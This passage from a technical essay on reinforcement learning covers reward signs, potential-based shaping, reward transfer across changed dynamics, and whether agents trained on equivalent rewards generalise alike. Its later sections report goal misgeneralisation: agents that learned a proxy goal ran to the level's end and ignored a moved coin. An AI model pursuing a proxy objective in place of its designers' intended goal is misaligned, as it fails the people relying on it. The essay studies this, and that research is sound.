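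A second model, Qwen3-4B, solved 94.0% of the test problems on the first attempt after training with negative rewards, and 93.9% after training with GRPO. Training with positive rewards didn't improve the model.

For example, suppose two of three possible responses are correct and each of the three has a probability of 1/3. With rewards of 1 and 0 and a step size of 1, sampling a correct response raises its probability to 0.58 and lowers that of the other correct response to 0.21. With rewards of 0 and −1, sampling the wrong response lowers its probability to 0.16 and raises that of each correct response to 0.42. The expected updates are equal, but positive rewards favour whichever correct response the model samples first. This is the committal behaviour that Chung and colleagues found with low baselines.

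The experiment isn't a clean comparison, though, because the two groups learned from different responses, and usually from different numbers of them. Zhu and colleagues also split each batch of responses into several updates, so the model had already changed by the later updates.

That last detail matters because a constant shift leaves the expected update unchanged only if the responses come from the current policy. Suppose that in the two-action example the policy now chooses the better action 90% of the time, but the learner is still using samples from when the odds were even. Adding c to both rewards changes the better action's expected logit update by

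c(0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.9) = −0.4c.

A positive constant therefore pulls the policy back towards the old one, and a negative constant pushes it further away.

Negative rewards can make training on old responses unstable, because the updates keep lowering a response's probability even after the model has stopped giving it. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reports that plain REINFORCE lost substantial accuracy when Llama 3 8B trained on increasingly outdated responses to school maths problems, and traces the problem to responses with negative rewards. So negative rewards, which may preserve variety when the samples are fresh, may cause damage when they are old. With RLOO or GRPO, a constant added to all rewards for a prompt still cancels when the samples are old, because both methods subtract the group average before the update.

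## Do agents trained on equivalent rewards act alike in new situations?

Agents trained on equivalent rewards can act differently in a new situation. If the designer trains new agents there on the old rewards, those rewards may no longer rank policies the same way. An old agent deployed without further training follows the policy it has already learned.

### Training again in a changed environment

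Potential shaping also preserves the ranking of policies in the new environment, because the telescoping sum contains no transition probabilities. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, therefore treat rewards that differ only by shaping as equivalent even when the transition probabilities change.

Knowing which transitions are possible, for example from the layout of a grid, usually gives the designer no further freedom if their probabilities are unknown. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) prove that potential shaping is still the only term that such a designer can add to any reward without ever changing the optimal policies. The proof assumes that whenever a state can lead to two different next states, two different actions could lead to them.

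The discount factor has to stay the same, though. The shaping in the three-state example used γ = 0.9. If a new agent uses γ = 0.4, the plain reward ranks the direct route above the detour (5 against 4), but the old shaped reward ranks it below (3 against 5). Recomputing the shaping with γ = 0.4 restores the order (3 against 2). A designer who learned the reward from data usually can't recompute the shaping, because the potential is mixed in with the rest of the reward.

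S'-redistribution can fail after even a small change in the transition probabilities. Suppose an action leads to x or y with equal probability in the old environment, and to x 60% of the time in the new one. The table shows three rewards that are equivalent in the old environment.

| Reward for x | Reward for y | Old average (50% x) | New average (60% x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 96 | −94 | 1 | 20 |
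| −104 | 106 | 1 | −20 |

If the only other action always earns 0, then under the third reward this action is the better choice in the old environment and the worse choice in the new one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the new averages can take any value wherever the dynamics have changed. They solve two equations for each changed action, one for the old average and one for the new. The equations always have a solution because two different probability distributions are never multiples of each other.

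A small change in the dynamics has a large effect only if the rewards are large. If the probability of x rises from 50% to 50.1%, the rewards for x and y must differ by 21,000 to bring the average down to −20. If the designer keeps all rewards between −10 and 10, the average can change by at most 0.02. Without such a limit, the average can change by any amount, even when the dynamics are very similar. Skalse and Abate show that rewards that fit a Boltzmann-type expert equally well can rank policies in almost opposite ways after any change in the dynamics.

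### Rewards that don't depend on the old dynamics

A designer can rule out S'-redistribution by using rewards that depend only on the state and the action, but then potential shaping may no longer preserve the ranking of policies in a new environment. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the shaping bonus in such a reward has to be attached to the action, based on where that action led in the original environment.

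In the three-state example, suppose a door between A and B closes, so an agent that tries to move from A to B stays in A. If the code computes the shaping from the actual next state, each attempt earns 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2. Trying forever is worth −2, so the agent does better by taking the exit for a reward of 3. If the code instead attaches the old bonus of 3.4 to the action, trying forever is worth 34, and the best policy is to keep trying to move to B.

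Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in a given set. They prove that a learned reward is disentangled under all dynamics if it meets three conditions:

- The true reward and the learned reward both depend only on the current state.
- The learned reward gives the right optimal policy in the training environment.
- The training environment links all of its states. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them.

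For shaping to depend only on the current state, all the states that can follow it must have the same potential. If these equalities link all states together, the potential is the same everywhere, so the learned reward can differ from the true one only by a constant.

Fu and colleagues also claim the converse, that a reward disentangled under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This claim is too strong, because potential shaping that uses the actual next state also preserves the optimal policy under all dynamics.

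Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) trains a classifier to distinguish an expert's transitions from the agent's. The classifier contains the expression g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). The function h can absorb shaping, and the designer uses only g as the reward in the new environment.

They tested this in three settings:

- In random environments with 16 states, a new agent trained on the state-only reward was optimal after the transition probabilities changed. With a reward that also depended on the action, the new agent was only slightly better than random.
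- In a maze, the agent had to go around a wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The rewards that depended on actions encouraged the old path, which was now blocked.
- A four-legged robot had to run after Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank two of its legs. Training on AIRL's state-only reward gave an average score of 130 over five runs, compared with 316 for the true reward. A policy copied from the original robot without retraining scored −59.

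The state-only restriction can also make the learned reward worse, because a state-only reward can't represent a task whose true reward depends on actions. When Fu and colleagues used AIRL to imitate experts without changing the environment, a simulated running robot scored 892 with a state-only reward and 1,840 with an unrestricted one.

Another approach is to learn the reward from experts in several environments. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves that two experts with the same reward can be enough for transfer to any dynamics, if their environments are sufficiently different. With one expert, the guarantee covers only small changes in dynamics. In the two-outcome example, the average rewards in the two environments determine the rewards for x and y, but an error of 0.1 in one average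 changes the difference between these rewards by 1. The same error would have a smaller effect if the probability of x differed more between the environments.

A designer can remove potential shaping from a learned reward to make it easier to inspect before reusing it. Jenner and Gleave do this by searching for the potential that brings as many rewards as possible close to zero. In a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal, their method approximately recovered this reward from several shaped versions. Rewards learned from demonstrations or preferences remained noisy, which suggests they differed from the true reward by more than shaping.

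Even if two rewards rank policies alike in the new environment, training there may produce different policies, for the reasons given in the earlier sections. Jenner and Gleave name this as a limitation of their method. A potential designed for the old environment can also mislead a new agent. In the maze, a potential based on distance along the old path would reward the agent for moving towards the wall that now blocks that path.

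### Deploying the trained policy

The essay *two notions of a goal* notes that after training stops, rewards no longer change how the agent chooses actions. The ranking of policies compares returns in the training environment, so it doesn't depend on what a policy would do in states that no policy could reach there. Even an optimal policy can take any action in states that it never visits, including ones that other policies could reach.

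The two agents provably act alike everywhere if the one trained on the plain reward has the fixed offset Φ(s) described earlier, which an ordinary agent lacks. With the offset, their networks have the same weights. Since the offset is also the same for every action in a state, both agents prefer the same actions, even in states they have never seen.

**The case for different behaviour** starts from how rewards affect a policy. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a reward is best understood as a signal that changes the agent's parameters, making some actions more likely in some situations. The trained policy is the result of these updates and need not contain any representation of the reward. Turner limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO.

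Turner adds that selecting agents for high reward also selects for anything that always accompanies the reward in training. If the agent earns a reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as reaching the goal. We can't use theorems that guarantee an optimal policy to predict which of these the agent learns, because they assume far more exploration than a real agent can do.

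Turner mentions reward shaping only in a footnote, as a counterexample to the idea that rewards represent what the designer ultimately wants. But Turner's argument also applies to equivalent rewards, because they update the agent differently and can lead it to have different experiences.

For example, suppose an agent chooses between a box with an apple, which earns 2, and a box with a pear, which earns 1, and either choice ends the episode. The agent learns a value for each fruit and adds up the values in a box. An agent trained on the plain reward learns 2 for an apple and 1 for a pear. An agent trained with a potential of 3 before the choice and 0 afterwards learns −1 for an apple and −2 for a pear. Both agents predict their rewards perfectly and choose the apple.

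Suppose the agents must now choose between a box with both fruits and a box with only an apple. The first agent values the boxes at 3 and 2, so it takes both fruits, while the second values them at −3 and −1, so it takes only the apple. If the fruits together are worth 3 and the potential is again 3, the shaped reward is 0 for both fruits and −1 for the apple, so the second agent's choice is wrong even by the reward it was trained on.

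**The case for similar behaviour** is that well-optimised policies can differ little in situations that training covered, whatever updates produced them. In the three-state example, taking the direct exit from A loses 4 compared with the best action, so a policy within 0.1 of the optimum can take that exit at most 2.5% of the time. Shaping doesn't change this loss, so the same limit applies under either reward.

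Broader training extends this constraint to more situations. If some training levels contain red objects that aren't the goal, an agent that seeks any red object earns less than one that seeks the goal, so training no longer favours both habits equally. Likewise, if the fruit agents had trained on boxes with both fruits, the second agent's mistake would have produced a prediction error.

The two arguments are compatible. The limit on mistakes depends on how often the policy visits a state and how much return a mistake there would lose, so there is no limit for states the policy never visits or for choices that don't affect the return. In those cases, behaviour depends on the training updates and how the model generalises from them. If an agent instead computes its plans from the reward function after deployment, the reward still affects its choices.

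### Do equally successful policies generalise differently?

A policy can do well in training and still pursue the wrong goal in new situations, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained agents on a platform game where a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents usually ignored it and ran to the end. Going to the coin and going to the end had earned the same reward in training. The experiment shows that training return doesn't determine how a policy generalises, but it didn't compare agents trained on equivalent rewards.

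Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026) found in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* that agents can solve the same task with different internal representations. They trained DQN and PPO on a maze with six two-way choices, using the same network except for the output layers. After both algorithms solved the maze, they compared the networks' internal activations for every pair of states.

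DQN represented two states similarly if they had equivalent positions in the maze, meaning that swapping matching states and actions would leave the task unchanged, whereas PPO did so if they had the same best action. Only 5% of the pairs with the same best action also had equivalent positions, so the two groupings were largely different.

A third algorithm, deep SARSA, learns values like DQN but collects its data like PPO. Its representations resembled DQN's, which suggests that the learning objective affects representations more than data collection does. Halvagal and colleagues used potential shaping to help SARSA converge, but they did not design this experiment to measure the effect of shaping.

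Halvagal and colleagues also trained agents on one of three Atari games and then continued training them on another, with new output layers. Early in training on the second game, DQN agents mostly did better than those that hadn't trained on the first, while PPO agents mostly showed no benefit or did worse. DQN didn't benefit when moving from Space Invaders to Pong, whose mirror symmetry has a different direction. Each setting had only three runs, and they describe the link between representations and transfer as a correlation.

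Halvagal and colleagues varied the algorithm but not the reward, so they didn't test whether shaping changes how an agent generalises. Their experiments do suggest one way it could. If a value-based network groups states partly by their values, then learning V − Φ instead of V could change which states it groups together, and so how it generalises.

*When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) compares agents whose rewards differ only by a transformation that preserves the ranking of policies. It trained ten PPO agents in a simulated trading game whose optimal strategy is known. Five received the plain reward, and five received the same reward with potential-based shaping, using the optimal values as the potential. Each shaped agent was paired with an unshaped one that had the same initial weights and market data. The average payoff was 1.57 higher with shaping (95% interval −5.00 to 8.14),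 and the shaped agent's actions were closer to the optimal ones in three of the five pairs. With so few runs, this is weak evidence for or against a difference, and the comparison didn't include unfamiliar situations.

The lava and wall experiments of Khabibullaev and Dandekar come closer to testing how agents act in new situations, because they ran the trained agents on new maps. But these maps were of the same kind as the training maps, and some agents had never learned the task, so the differences in success don't measure generalisation alone.

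Other researchers change the training reward to improve generalisation. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy on a shaped reward, tests it in separate validation environments, and adjusts the reward to improve performance there. The adjustments can change which policy is optimal, so any improvement could come from the new ranking of policies.

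None of these experiments trained agents on two rewards that rank policies identically and then compared the behavior of equally successful policies in unfamiliar situations. Such a test may exist elsewhere.
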